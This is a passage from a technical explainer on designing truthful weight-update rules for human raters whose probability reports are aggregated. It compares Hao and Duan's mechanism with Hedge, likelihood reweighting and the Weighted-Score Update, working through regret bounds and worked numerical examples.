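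If a round contains many comparisons, the system should add or average the losses before applying the factor. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each report still has its own honest optimum, however the outcomes are related. Multiplying a separate factor for each comparison is riskier. Suppose two questions have the same answer, for example because they concern the same stretch of road, and α is 0.5. A rater who believes 0.7 maximises

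0.7·[1 − 0.5(1 − r)²]² + 0.3·[1 − 0.5r²]²

and does best to report about 0.76 on both questions, even though each factor is proper on its own.

### Absolute loss

Absolute loss, |r − y|, looks like a small change from quadratic loss. But a rater with belief q now expects to lose

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + (1 − 2q)r

This is a straight line in r, so the best report is always at one end. The rater with a belief of 0.49 therefore reports 0, and he would report 1 if his belief were 0.51. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's full example, a second rater is certain that the outcome will be 1. If both reported honestly, their equally weighted average would be 0.745, which clearly favours 1. Instead, they report 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, a tie.

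This is because absolute loss rewards people for reporting a median, and the median of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 is itself 0 or 1 unless the chances are exactly even. FiveThirtyEight nevertheless used absolute loss as a main measure of pollsters' performance when Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote their paper in 2017. Absolute loss is also a natural measure for a developer who counts wrong labels, because if the system turns an average A into a label by choosing the first response with probability A, the chance that the label is wrong is |A − y|.

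A developer could judge the system by absolute loss but still update weights with a proper rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers study how well this can work in the worst case. They compare the same two totals as regret does, but take their ratio after many rounds rather than their difference.

For systems that must answer 0 or 1 without randomising, the usual update of 1 − α|r − y| keeps the ratio down to 2 if raters are honest. If raters instead maximise their weights, the ratio can reach 4. Suppose one rater always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the system's answer. Suppose also that whenever a rater is wrong, his belief is only just on the wrong side of 0.5, so his true loss is about a half. The system loses 1 every round, while one of the raters is wrong in at most half of the rounds. That rater's average loss is therefore at most about a quarter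 per round, against 1 for the system.

Replacing the update with one based on the spherical score makes honesty optimal and guarantees a ratio of at most 2 + √2 (about 3.41). No truthful update in this class can get down to 2, because proper scores and absolute loss can rate the same reports differently. A rater who always says 0.5 has the same absolute loss as one who is always certain but right only every other time. A strictly proper rule must give the first rater more weight, because otherwise someone who believes 0.5 would have no strict incentive to report it. If the first rater later becomes confident and wrong, his weight stays too high for too long. The ratio can therefore reach at least 2.2 under the spherical rule and 2.25 under the quadratic one.

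Randomising helps but does not remove the problem. With honest raters, a randomised system can bring the ratio down to 1, so its regret per round vanishes. Roughgarden and Schrijvers's best truthful version guarantees a ratio of at most 2.62. It uses the quadratic score for the weights and answers 1 with a probability equal to the weighted average, except that it rounds averages within 0.382 of 0 or 1 to that value. The rounding is needed because the quadratic score hardly changes near a correct, confident report. Without it, the system could keep making small losses while the raters who caused them lost almost no weight.

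They also prove that no randomised system in this class, truthful or not, has vanishing regret under absolute loss when raters maximise their weights. For untruthful updates, the proof assumes that each belief has a single best report, and that this report either changes continuously with the belief or sometimes fails to rise when the belief does. The class contains only systems that multiply each rater's weight by a factor based on that rater's own report and the outcome, and that predict from the weighted average, so a design outside it might do better.

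These are worst cases, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers's simulations gave better results. Ten simulated raters switched at random between being well informed and leaning towards the wrong answer. After 10,000 rounds, the loss under the truthful updates was about 1.02 times the best rater's, while the ratio for the standard update, with raters exaggerating, had levelled off between 1.15 and 1.2. After 200,000 rounds, the ratios were about 1.003 and 1.14. The simulated raters misreported exactly as the theory predicts, so the gap shows the extra loss if raters fully exploited the standard update.

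The impossibility result does not apply to quadratic loss, so a developer who can use that loss both to set the weights and to measure the system's performance avoids the conflict.

### Exponential updating

A proper loss is still not enough if the system applies it in the wrong way. Hedge, one of the best-known algorithms for learning from experts, multiplies each weight by an exponential factor:

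w(t+1) = w(t)·exp(−η(r − y)²)

Here η is the step size. Hao and Duan observe that crowdsourcing systems based on this kind of updating largely assume truthful reports. A rater who wants the highest expected next weight maximises

q·exp(−η(1 − r)²) + (1 − q)·exp(−ηr²)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero and taking logarithms gives

ln[r/(1 − r)] = ln[q/(1 − q)] + η(2r − 1)

The left side is the log-odds of the report, and the right side is the log-odds of the belief plus an extra term. The extra term is positive when r is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so the rater's best report is farther from 0.5 than his belief. For q = 0.7, the best report is about 0.81 at η = 1 and about 0.709 at η = 0.1.

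For small η, the size of the exaggeration has a simple formula. Near q, the log-odds of r exceed those of q by approximately (r − q)/[q(1 − q)], and the extra term is approximately η(2q − 1). Setting these equal gives

r − q ≈ η·q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

At q = 0.7 and η = 0.1, this is 0.0084, close to the exact result. At η = 1, the approximation gives a report of 0.784, so it understates the exaggeration when the step is large. The distortion is zero at beliefs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and greatest at about 0.21 and 0.79, where it is roughly 0.096η.

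The cause is the curvature of the exponential. The factor exp(−ηℓ) falls steeply for small losses ℓ and more gently for large ones. A rater therefore gains from making his loss smaller in the likely case, even if it becomes much larger in the unlikely one, which makes him risk-seeking. Above η = 2, this effect leads even a rater with a belief of 0.5 to report a different probability. At η = 3, his best report is about 0.93 or 0.07.

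The problem is minor with a small step such as η = 0.05, where no rater moves his report by more than about half a percentage point. But Hedge has its best regret guarantee for quadratic loss with a larger step. Freeman and colleagues cite Kivinen and Warmuth's result that, if the system averages the reports, a suitable η keeps regret on the order of ln N regardless of the number of rounds. The usual choice is a constant η = 0.5, at which a rater who believes 0.7 reports about 0.75.

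That distortion can cancel the benefit. Suppose every rater correctly believes that the first response has a 70% chance of being preferred. If they all report 0.75, the system's loss is about 0.0025 higher per round than with honest reports, or about 25 higher over 10,000 rounds. For five raters, the theoretical limit on regret measured against their reports is still about 3.2, but that limit would apply to their beliefs only if they reported honestly.

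The simple fix is to replace exp(−ηℓ) with 1 − ηℓ. For a loss of 1 and a step of 0.1, the factors are 0.905 and 0.9, so the weights barely change, but quadratic loss now gives exactly honest reports. The regret guarantee is weaker, however, and grows with the square root of the number of rounds. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) also finds that the usual forms of two broad families of learning algorithms, online mirror descent and follow-the-regularised-leader, which include Hedge, do not elicit honest reports. It recommends updates that are linear in a proper loss.

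Being linear in quadratic loss is enough to make a factor truthful, but it isn't required. The spherical factor isn't linear in quadratic loss, but it is truthful because it is itself a proper score. The equivalence theorem covers all such cases, as long as raters want to increase their weight, not their share of the total weight.

The distortion also shrinks with the step η when raters care about their chance of being selected. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that multiplicative weights with quadratic scores is approximately truthful, within a distance of 4η, for η below 0.25. This limit is loose, allowing a distance of 0.4 at η = 0.1. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023) explain in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* that when the step is tuned to T rounds, the distance is of the order of 1/√T and regret still grows only as √T.

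### Reweighting by likelihood

Bayesian statistics suggests another update. To compare several models, a statistician multiplies the weight of each by the probability it gave to what actually happened. Applied to raters, this gives

w(t+1) = w(t)·r if y = 1

w(t+1) = w(t)·(1 − r) if y = 0

The method is sound when the probabilities come from models with no stake in the result. A rater who wants the highest expected next weight, however, maximises

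qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)r

The rater's expected next weight is linear in his report r, so he maximizes it by reporting 1 if his belief is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. With a weight of 1 and a belief of 0.6, he expects a next weight of 0.52 if he is honest and 0.6 if he reports 1. Likelihood reweighting multiplies his weight by 1 − |r − y|, where y is the outcome, so it is the absolute-loss update with a step size of 1.

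Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that the same problem affects forecasts of continuous quantities. A forecaster whose true belief is a bell curve can raise his expected score by reporting a narrow, flat distribution around its centre.

A rater who reports 1 and is wrong has zero weight from then on, so someone who cares about later rounds may prefer a less extreme report. Honesty is exactly optimal if he values the logarithm of his next weight, because his expected gain is then q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), the expected logarithmic score. Under the same assumption, Hedge with quadratic loss is also truthful, because the logarithm turns its exponential factor back into −η(r − y)².

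The same change of objective gives raters a reason to misreport under the linear update with quadratic loss. With a belief of 0.7 and α = 0.1, a rater who values the logarithm of his next weight reports about 0.692, which is slightly too cautious. A developer who pays raters in proportion to their weights should therefore use the linear update with quadratic loss, while one who pays according to the logarithm of the weights should use the exponential update.

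## Keeping reports honest over many rounds

A rater who reports week after week has more to think about than his next weight. He could accept a lower weight now for a higher one later, or use an early report to make later rounds easier. Hao and Duan designed their online weighted aggregation mechanism for raters who care about the whole process. If a round contains m comparisons, the system averages the rater's quadratic losses on them and updates his weight once:

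L(t) = (1/m) · Σⱼ (rⱼ − yⱼ)²

w(t+1) = w(t) · [1 − α·L(t)]

Every rater starts with a weight of 1. The update rule is old, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers had already shown that raters who care about their next weight do best under it by reporting honestly. Hao and Duan add the claim that honesty is also best for a rater who wants to maximize the expected sum of their weights over all rounds.

### Three rounds with numbers

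Suppose three raters judge two comparisons per round, and α is 0.4.

| Round and outcomes | Rater | Reports | Mean loss | Factor | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| | 2 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| | 3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.650 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Round 2: 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| | 2 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.170 | 0.932 | 0.856 |
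| | 3 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Round 3: 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| | 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.936 | 0.801 |
| | 3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.565 | 0.774 | 0.458 |

In round 1, for example, rater 2 loses 0.16 on the first comparison and 0.25 on the second. His mean loss is 0.205, so his factor is 1 − 0.4 × 0.205 = 0.918.

No weight rises, so rater 1 gains influence only because the other weights fall faster. His share of the total weight grows from 33% to 43%. Rater 3, who is usually wrong, still has 21% after three rounds. The system's total loss over those rounds is 0.55, compared with 0.61 for equal weights and 0.10 for rater 1 alone.

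### The proof by backward induction

Hao and Duan prove truthfulness by calculating that an honest report gives the highest expected next weight. They then state that any deviation also lowers every later weight. This holds only under certain conditions, which appear when the argument works backwards from the final round.

Let the rater value w(2) + … + w(T+1), so that his last report counts too. Write f(t) for the factor 1 − α·L(t). Let F(t) be the largest sum of later weights he can expect at the start of round t, for each unit of weight he then has. Nothing follows the last round, so F(T+1) = 0. In round t he chooses his reports to maximise

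w(t) · E[ f(t) · (1 + F(t+1)) ]

The 1 stands for the next weight itself and F(t+1) for all the weights after it.

In the last round, the rater's objective is w(T)·E[f(T)]. Quadratic loss is strictly proper, so honest reports maximise this objective, and F(T) is an honest rater's expected factor. One round earlier, f(T−1) is multiplied by 1 + F(T). If 1 + F(T) doesn't depend on his report or the outcome, it comes out of the expectation, and he again maximises E[f(T−1)] by reporting honestly. The same argument applies to every earlier round.

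Later rounds also increase the loss from an early lie. With two rounds of one comparison each, α = 0.4 and a belief of 0.7 both times, an honest rater expects a factor of 0.916 per round, so F(2) is 0.916 and his expected total is 0.916 × 1.916 = 1.755. If he reports 0.9 in the first round, his expected factor for that round drops to 0.9 and his expected total to 1.724. The lie lowers his expected total by 0.031, compared with a loss of 0.016 if only the next weight mattered.

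The proof also covers raters who discount the future or care more about some rounds than others. The 1 in the formula then becomes whatever non-negative value the rater puts on that round's weight.

### What the proof takes for granted

The rater's report must not change his beliefs, in this round or in later ones. Hao and Duan's 2024 version doesn't quite guarantee this, because raters in each round compare responses from a model shaped by the previous round's labels. A rater might therefore push the model towards responses he finds easy to judge. Suppose α is 0.5, his belief in round one is 0.5, and every 0.1 he adds to his report lowers his expected loss in round two by 0.005. If only the final weight counts, he does best to report 0.525. In a large group, one report barely alters the model, so the real effect is probably much smaller. The 2026 version relies on physical facts, but reports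 can change these too if the navigation service sends drivers away from a route that raters have called congested.

α must be at most 1 so that the factor is never negative. With α = 1.5, a rater who is certain and wrong gets a factor of −0.5 and so a negative weight. In the next round he would want the smallest possible factor, so he would try to be as wrong as he could. Hao and Duan's regret proof already requires α to be below 0.5. Their formula for α meets this condition for five raters when there are at least 6 rounds, and for 100 raters when there are at least 17.

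The proof also assumes that the rater cares only about his weights, so it does not cover someone who wants a larger share or a particular kind of model. It does not account for effort either. With α = 0.05, a rater who studies a question and cuts his expected loss from 0.25 to 0.15 raises his next weight by about half a percent, and he may not think that is worth the trouble.

Honesty can also fail when raters can leave and return under a new name. Because weights only fall, a newcomer with a weight of 1 has more influence than any existing rater who has made an imperfect report, so any such rater would gain by registering again. Lowering the starting weight to 0.5 still leaves some raters with a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a rater with a weight of 0.52 believes 0.6, and α is 0.4. After an honest report, his weight falls below 0.5 whatever happens, so he re-registers and has 0.5. If he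 reports 1 instead, he keeps 0.52 when he is right and re-registers when he is wrong, for an average of 0.512. He gains by exaggerating because re-registering limits his loss when he is wrong.

Hao and Duan do consider newcomers, though only honest ones who start with less weight than an established rater. They prove that a more accurate newcomer overtakes the established rater in expected weight within about

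ln(w_old / w_new) / (α·Δ)

rounds, where w_old and w_new are the two weights when he arrives and Δ is the smallest gap between their expected losses in any later round. For five raters and 500 rounds, α is about 0.053. A newcomer with half the established rater's weight and a gap of 0.1 then needs up to 130 rounds. Hao and Duan call this quick, but it is a quarter of the whole process.

### When an outcome makes later rounds easier

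The remaining condition is that the rater can learn nothing from this round's outcome about how well he will do later. In Hao and Duan's 2024 model, each rater "independently realizes" his preference for each comparison, and this assumption may be meant to satisfy the condition. Neither version of the paper states the condition explicitly or tests what happens without it.

Suppose a driver reports on whether Route A will be congested in each of two rounds. His belief for round one is 0.5. If the road is congested (outcome 1), he knows it will stay congested in round two, so he will lose nothing in that round. If it is clear (outcome 0), his belief for round two will be 0.5, and he will expect to lose 0.25. With α = 0.5, his factor in round two is therefore 1 after a congested first round and 0.875 on average after a clear one.

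A unit of weight is now worth more to him after outcome 1, because he will lose less of it later. If he cares only about his final weight, he maximises

0.5 · [1 − 0.5(1 − r)²] · 1 + 0.5 · [1 − 0.5r²] · 0.875

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − r = 0.875r, so his best report is r = 0.533, which is above his belief of 0.5. If he values the weights after both rounds, the multipliers become 2 and 1.875, and his best report is 0.516, still above his belief.

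The general rule has a simple form. Let F₁ be the value of all the later weights he expects per unit of next weight if the outcome is 1, counting the next weight itself if he values it, and let F₀ be the same if the outcome is 0. Then

r / (1 − r) = [q / (1 − q)] · (F₁ / F₀)

He multiplies his honest odds by the ratio of the two values, which shifts his report towards the outcome that would make the future easier for him.

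In the two-round example, reporting 0.533 raises the rater's expected final weight only slightly, from 0.8203 to 0.8208. But the effect can build up over a long process, even though α is smaller when there are more rounds. Suppose there are five raters and 500 rounds with Hao and Duan's α, and the first outcome determines whether a rater will be certain or at 0.5 in all 499 later rounds. Then F₁ is 500 and F₀ is about 75, and a rater with a belief of 0.5 should report 0.87. He gains only about 0.7% in total weight, but his label is badly wrong. Few first outcomes could reveal so much, so in a real process the distortion would come from many outcomes that each reveal a little.

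The regret theorem depends on this condition as well, because it assumes honest reports.

### Correlated comparisons in the same round

Correlation within a round does no harm, because the system averages the losses before it changes the weight. So two questions about the same stretch of road can go into one batch.

If the same two questions go into successive rounds and the outcome arrives between the rounds, the rater knows the second answer whichever way the first one went. F₁ and F₀ are then equal, so he reports honestly. If the outcome arrives after he has answered both, the system multiplies a separate factor for each question, and he exaggerates on both. Hao and Duan assume that outcomes arrive by the end of each update cycle, so a developer who uses delayed data should make the rounds long enough for that to be true and keep related questions together.

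### An additive update

Subtracting the loss would remove the problem of correlation between rounds altogether:

w(t+1) = w(t) − α·L(t)

Each loss now lowers every later weight by the same fixed amount, whatever happens in other rounds. The sum of the rater's weights is therefore a constant minus a weighted sum of his losses, so he minimises each expected loss separately by reporting his belief. This still requires that his reports cannot influence later questions.

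Keeping reports honest this way slows learning. α must be at most 1/T to keep every weight from going negative over T rounds. If one rater is always right and another always says 0.5, then with α = 1/T their weights end at 1 and 0.75, so the uninformative rater still has 43% of the total. The system's loss per round falls only from 0.0625 to about 0.046, and regret still grows linearly with T. Under the multiplicative rule with 500 rounds and Hao and Duan's α, the same rater ends with about 1% of the total weight.

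A larger α with a floor at zero would separate the raters faster. But a rater close to the floor has little left to lose, so he may gamble on an extreme report.

### How the regret bound works

Hao and Duan prove that, if raters are honest and α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T),

regret ≤ 3√(T ln N / 2)

The proof bounds the total weight of all raters, W(t), from above and below. Here ℓᵢ(t) is rater i's mean loss in round t, and L* is the best rater's total loss over all T rounds.

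The total weight at the end is at least the best rater's own weight, which is the product of his factors. For α below 0.5, the inequality ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x² applies to each factor. No loss exceeds 1, so

ln W(T+1) ≥ −α·L* − α²T

The upper limit comes from the average loss of the raters, weighted by their shares:

ℓ̄(t) = Σᵢ sᵢ(t)·ℓᵢ(t)

In each round the total weight shrinks by the factor 1 − α·ℓ̄(t). Hao and Duan replace the linear factors with exponentials and apply Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities. (The 2026 version misprints the lemma with a 2 where the 2024 version correctly has an 8, but the final result uses the 8.) The logarithm of the total then changes by at most −α·ℓ̄(t) + α²/8 per round. The starting total is N, so

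ln W(T+1) ≤ ln N − α·Σₜ ℓ̄(t) + α²T/8

Putting the two limits together and dividing by α gives

Σₜ ℓ̄(t) − L* ≤ ln N/α + 9αT/8

The first term on the right comes from learning slowly, and the second comes from reacting too strongly to each round. Setting them equal minimizes their sum and gives Hao and Duan's α and the bound.

The system reports the weighted average of the raters' reports. Quadratic loss is convex, so the system's loss never exceeds the weighted average of the raters' losses. In the three-round example above, the raters' share-weighted losses add up to 0.72, while the system's loss is 0.55.

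The term α²T/8 in the proof is unnecessary because ln(1 − x) is never more than −x. Without it, the best step is √(ln N / T) and the bound is 2√(T ln N), about 6% lower. Freeman and colleagues prove the same bound for a rule that is also truthful for raters who care about their next share.

### What the bound is worth

The table gives the bound for five raters, along with the limit for Hedge (the exponential update) when raters are honest and the system averages their reports.

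| Rounds T | Hao and Duan's α | Bound on total regret | Per round | Hedge with honest raters, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 269 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

A system that ignored its raters and always reported 0.5 would lose 0.25 per round, so its regret could never exceed 0.25 per round. At 100 rounds, the guarantee in Hao and Duan's theorem is slightly weaker than that. At 20 rounds, the length of their fine-tuning experiment, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, so evidence for any good result there has to come from the experiment itself. The theorem's bound on regret per round drops below 0.25 after 116 rounds with five raters and after 332 with 100 raters. At the weekly pace Hao and Duan suggest, 116 rounds would take more than two years.

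More comparisons per round don't lower the bound, because the system averages them into one loss. If the system in the fine-tuning experiment had updated after each of the 20,000 items in a round, the 20 rounds would have become 400,000 and the bound would have fallen to about 0.004. But related items would then be in different rounds, where correlation can make honest reporting suboptimal. Smaller batches therefore speed up learning but weaken protection against misreporting.

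The bound is also a worst case over all possible outcomes and beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers quote a standard guarantee for this kind of update that depends on how good the best rater is. In the notation used here, it limits regret to

ln N/α + α·L*

This bound also applies to the averaged version because the loss is convex. Suppose the best of five raters loses 0.05 per round over 100 rounds, so L* is 5. With α = 0.12, regret is at most 0.14 per round, half of what the theorem gives. With α = 0.4, it is at most 0.06. A developer who expects at least one very good rater should therefore use a larger step than Hao and Duan's formula gives, although he can't know L* in advance.

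The system's operator may not know the number of rounds, T, in advance. Freeman and colleagues mention the usual remedy for their own rule, the doubling trick, which raises regret only by a constant factor. The system runs for a short period, restarts with equal weights for a period twice as long, and so on. With Hao and Duan's rule, every restart would create another last round, in which raters have no reason to be careful unless their final weight for that period matters to them.

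### The accuracy cost compared with Hedge

Hedge's much lower limit for honest raters comes from the shape of its update. For η up to 0.5, the function exp(−η(r − y)²) is concave in r, meaning that its value at an average is at least the average of its values. This gives

exp(−η(A − y)²) ≥ Σᵢ sᵢ·exp(−η(rᵢ − y)²)

The right side is exactly the factor by which the total weight shrinks in that round. Multiplying over all rounds, and noting that the best rater alone ends with a weight of exp(−η·L*), gives

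regret ≤ ln N / η

At η = 0.5 and N = 5, this is the 3.2 behind the last column of the table.

The truthful rule can't use the large constant step. Suppose one rater always says 0.5, while another is always certain and is wrong in 22% of rounds. Their average losses are 0.25 and 0.22, so the bold rater is better. Under Hedge with η = 0.5, the bold rater's weight after 100 rounds is about 4.5 times the cautious rater's. Under the linear rule with α = 0.5, the cautious rater's weight is almost 7 times the bold rater's. A single loss of 1 halves a weight, while four losses of 0.25 only multiply it by 0.59, so the linear rule penalizes uneven performance. In the long run the system follows the worse rater and adds about 0.03 to its regret in every round. A smaller α corrects the ranking but slows learning, which produces the √T.

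It is not clear that honest reporting requires this much regret. Freeman and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a truthful algorithm could have a better bound for losses like the quadratic one, and Sadeghi and Fazel still listed the question as open in 2023. In both papers, raters want the system to select them. Stronger requirements appear to increase regret. Komiyama (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, obtains regret of order √(TN) when raters plan ahead to be selected, so √N replaces √(ln N). For systems that see only one rater's report per round, *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on the regret of Freeman and colleagues' truthful algorithm.

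There is some evidence that the truthful rule performs worse on real data. Freeman and colleagues ran several algorithms on forecasts of 267 American football games, and Hedge outperformed the update that Hao and Duan use when both received the same reports. That comparison leaves out misreporting, which the truthful rule is meant to address.

Misreporting doesn't always reverse the result, though. In the earlier example, where all the raters believe 0.7 but exaggerate to 0.75, the damage and Hedge's own limit add up to about 28 over 10,000 rounds, far below the truthful rule's guarantee of 269. The truthful rule would have no regret there because all the raters agree, but a developer cannot conclude from the guarantees alone that the truthful rule will produce better labels.

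If raters care only about money, the developer can avoid most of the conflict by separating each rater's pay from their weight. After every round, he pays each rater in proportion to 1 − L(t), and he combines the reports using separate Hedge weights. Honest reports are best even when outcomes are correlated across rounds, because the Hedge weights don't affect pay, and Hedge's stronger guarantee applies. This does not work for raters who also want influence, because they would exaggerate to raise their Hedge weights.

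## When raters compete for a share of the total weight

A rater's influence on the average depends on his share of the total weight. Hao and Duan use this point to explain why it does no harm that all weights fall over time. However, their proof of truthfulness is about a rater's weight rather than his share, which he can sometimes increase by misreporting.

### How dividing by the total changes the best report

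Let w be a rater's next weight and W the sum of the others' next weights, so that his next share is w / (w + W). W depends on the outcome, because the outcome determines how much weight the others lose. The same amount of weight therefore gives him a larger share under one outcome than under the other, and he can gain by leaning his report towards the outcome where the share is larger.

Freeman and colleagues show this with a rater who believes 0.5 while everyone else reports 0. Suppose there are three raters, each with weight 1, and the system uses quadratic loss with α = 0.5.

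| Report | Outcome | His weight | Others' total weight | His share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.4667 | 0.3855 |
| | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 0.3043 | |
| 0.533 (best) | 1 | 0.891 | 1 | 0.4712 | 0.3857 |
| | 0 | 0.858 | 2 | 0.3002 | |

The misreport lowers his expected weight from 0.8750 to 0.8745 but raises his expected share by about 0.0002. An extra 0.01 of weight adds about 0.0028 to his share if the outcome is 1, when the others lose half their weight, but only 0.0024 if the outcome is 0.

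With one comparison per round, this update is the same as Hao and Duan's. Their truthfulness result therefore holds for raters who want more weight, but not for those who want a larger share of the total weight.

The distortion grows with the number of raters. If 99 of 100 raters report 0, the remaining rater's best report is about 0.66, which raises his expected share by about 1.5%. A small step α limits the distortion, because in a large group the rater multiplies his honest odds by at most 1/(1 − α). Hao and Duan's formula gives α ≈ 0.09 for 100 raters and 500 rounds, and with that step he would report 0.52.

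The rater's best report depends on how many other raters there are and on what they report, which he has to guess. If the other two raters in the table reported 1, he would report 0.467. With only one other rater, who reports 0, he would lean towards 0 and report about 0.486, because an outcome of 1 would leave him with most of the total weight, and extra weight adds little to a large share.

Other standard ways of setting shares can have worse problems. A system could use gradient descent, which moves the shares a small step in the direction that reduces the system's squared error. Freeman and colleagues consider ten raters with equal shares, where nine report 0 and the tenth believes 0.6. They show that the tenth rater gains by reporting 0.61 instead of 0.6 for practically any step size. By their formula, he does best to report 1 when the step is small. If the outcome is 1, a high report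 increases his share a lot because it pulled the average up. If the outcome is 0, he loses little because he moved the average only slightly.

### Should a rater's objective be weight or share?

Freeman and colleagues chose the share of total weight because reputation is relative. Sadeghi and Fazel agree, noting that when a system picks one rater at random, each rater's chance of being picked is their share.

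Hao and Duan call the expected sum of weights the natural objective and cite earlier work on reputation in crowdsourcing. This sum measures payment well if a developer pays a fixed rate for each unit of weight. But if the developer divides a fixed budget among the raters in proportion to their weights, each rater's payment depends on their share of the total weight.

Hao and Duan also present their mechanism as an alternative to money, because settling a payment with every mobile user for every query would be costly. Without payments, a rater's main reward is influence, which depends on the rater's share of the total weight. Share is therefore the better objective in Hao and Duan's setting. The weight itself is a suitable objective when a developer pays per unit of weight or publishes each rater's score on a fixed scale.

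Designing a truthful update is also harder when raters want a larger share of the total weight. Any strictly proper loss gives a truthful update if raters only want more weight, so Roughgarden and Schrijvers concentrated on absolute loss, which is not proper. Even quadratic loss, which is strictly proper, needs a new update once raters care about their share.

### Removing the denominator

Let ℓ be a rater's loss in this round and ℓ̄ the average loss of all raters, weighted by their shares. Under the usual rule, with s as his current share, his next share is

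s(t+1) = s·(1 − αℓ) / (1 − αℓ̄)

Subtracting s from both sides gives the change in his share:

s(t+1) − s = α·s·(ℓ̄ − ℓ) / (1 − αℓ̄)

The numerator compares the rater with the average. The denominator makes the step larger in rounds where the raters as a group do badly. In the three-rater example with honest reporting, the denominator is 0.625 if the outcome is 1 and 0.958 if it is 0, so a gain counts for much more when the outcome is 1.

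The repair is to drop the denominator:

s(t+1) = s·[1 − α(ℓ − ℓ̄)]

The shares still add up to 1 because the share-weighted sum of ℓ − ℓ̄ is zero, so raters with below-average losses gain exactly as much share as the others give up. The system therefore doesn't need to divide by the total, the step that let raters benefit from misreporting. Freeman and colleagues call this rule the Weighted-Score Update (WSU).

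### Wagering mechanisms

Freeman and colleagues arrived at WSU through wagering mechanisms, which Nicolas Lambert and co-authors introduced in 2008. Each person reports a probability for an event and wagers some money. Once the outcome is known, the organiser divides the whole pool among the participants according to their accuracy. The mechanism is budget-balanced, meaning it pays out exactly what people put in, so the organiser takes no financial risk. Nobody can lose more than their own wager.

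In Lambert and co-authors' weighted-score version, someone who wagers m receives

m·(1 − ℓ + ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is now the average loss weighted by wagers. Suppose three people wager $10, $6 and $4 and report 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The outcome is 1, so their losses are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, and the weighted average is 0.223. They receive $11.83, $5.84 and $2.33, which add up to $20. (The formula that Freeman and colleagues print leaves out the division by total wagers in ℓ̄, so it balances only if the wagers add up to 1.)

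In each round of WSU, every rater wagers a fraction α of his share and keeps the rest. He cannot choose the size of the wager, so his only decision is what to report.

Setting α to 1 would make raters wager their whole share, but Freeman and colleagues point out that a good rater could then take a long time to recover from one bad round. Suppose ten raters have equal shares, and one is certain and wrong while the rest are certain and right. The wrong rater's share drops from 0.1 to 0.01 if α is 1, but only to 0.0955 if α is 0.05.

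### Why WSU is truthful

A rater's own loss also enters the average ℓ̄, with his share as its weight. Separating it from the other raters' losses gives

s(t+1) = s·[1 − α(1 − s)·ℓ + α·(sum of the others' losses, each times its share)]

The rater cannot influence the last term. The rest decreases linearly with his own loss, so he wants to minimize his expected loss. Under a proper loss, he does that by reporting his belief, whatever the others report.

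With quadratic loss, a misreport lowers his expected next share by

α·s·(1 − s)·(r − q)²

This is positive for any share strictly between 0 and 1, so honesty is strictly best. The incentive is strongest at a share of one half and weak near 0 and 1. For the same misreport, a rater with a share of 0.9 loses about a third as much as one with a share of 0.5. A dominant rater therefore has a weak incentive to be careful, even though his errors do the most damage.

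In the three-rater example, the rater who believes 0.5 now has an expected next share of

1/3 + [1 − (1 − r)² − r²] / 18

This is highest at r = 0.5, where it equals 0.3611. Reporting 0.533 would cost him about 0.0001.

The proof covers only the next round's share. A rater who plans further ahead can sometimes gain slightly by misreporting under WSU.

### The regret bound for WSU

The regret proof is shorter than Hao and Duan's because no share can exceed 1. Every rater starts with a share of 1/N, and the best rater's final share is 1/N times the product of his factors. Let D(t) be his loss minus the average loss in round t. Then

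1 ≥ (1/N) · Πₜ [1 − α·D(t)]

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x², which holds for x up to 0.5, gives

0 ≥ −ln N − α·Σₜ D(t) − α²·Σₜ D(t)²

The sum of −D(t) is the average rater's total loss minus the best rater's. If the system follows one rater at random each round, this is its expected regret. If it averages the reports instead, its regret is no larger, because quadratic loss is convex. Each D(t)² is at most 1, so dividing by α gives

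regret ≤ ln N/α + α·T

With α = √(ln N / T), both terms are equal and the bound is 2√(T ln N). The proof works only if α is at most 0.5, which requires at least 4 ln N rounds. For five raters and 500 rounds, the bound is about 57, slightly below Hao and Duan's 60.

If the operator doesn't know T and uses the doubling trick, the bound rises to about 6.8√(T ln N), and raters again have no reason to be careful just before each restart.

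WSU thus makes truthful reporting optimal for raters who want larger shares, and its worst-case guarantee is no weaker than that of the usual multiplicative rule. However, it reacts less strongly when most raters do badly. In the three-rater example, an outcome of 1 raises the honest rater's share from 0.333 to 0.417, compared with 0.467 under the usual rule. With a small α, the two rules are almost the same because the denominator lies between 1 − α and 1. This explains why they had almost identical regret on Freeman and colleagues' football data.

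Hao and Duan do not compare their mechanism with WSU. They cite Freeman and colleagues' paper, but conclude that existing schemes for strategic raters rely on payments, handle only one-off or offline questions, or lack vanishing regret when raters interact repeatedly and outcomes can be checked. WSU has none of these limits. For raters who want influence in the next round, WSU is a better choice than Hao and Duan's rule.

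### Choosing a panel

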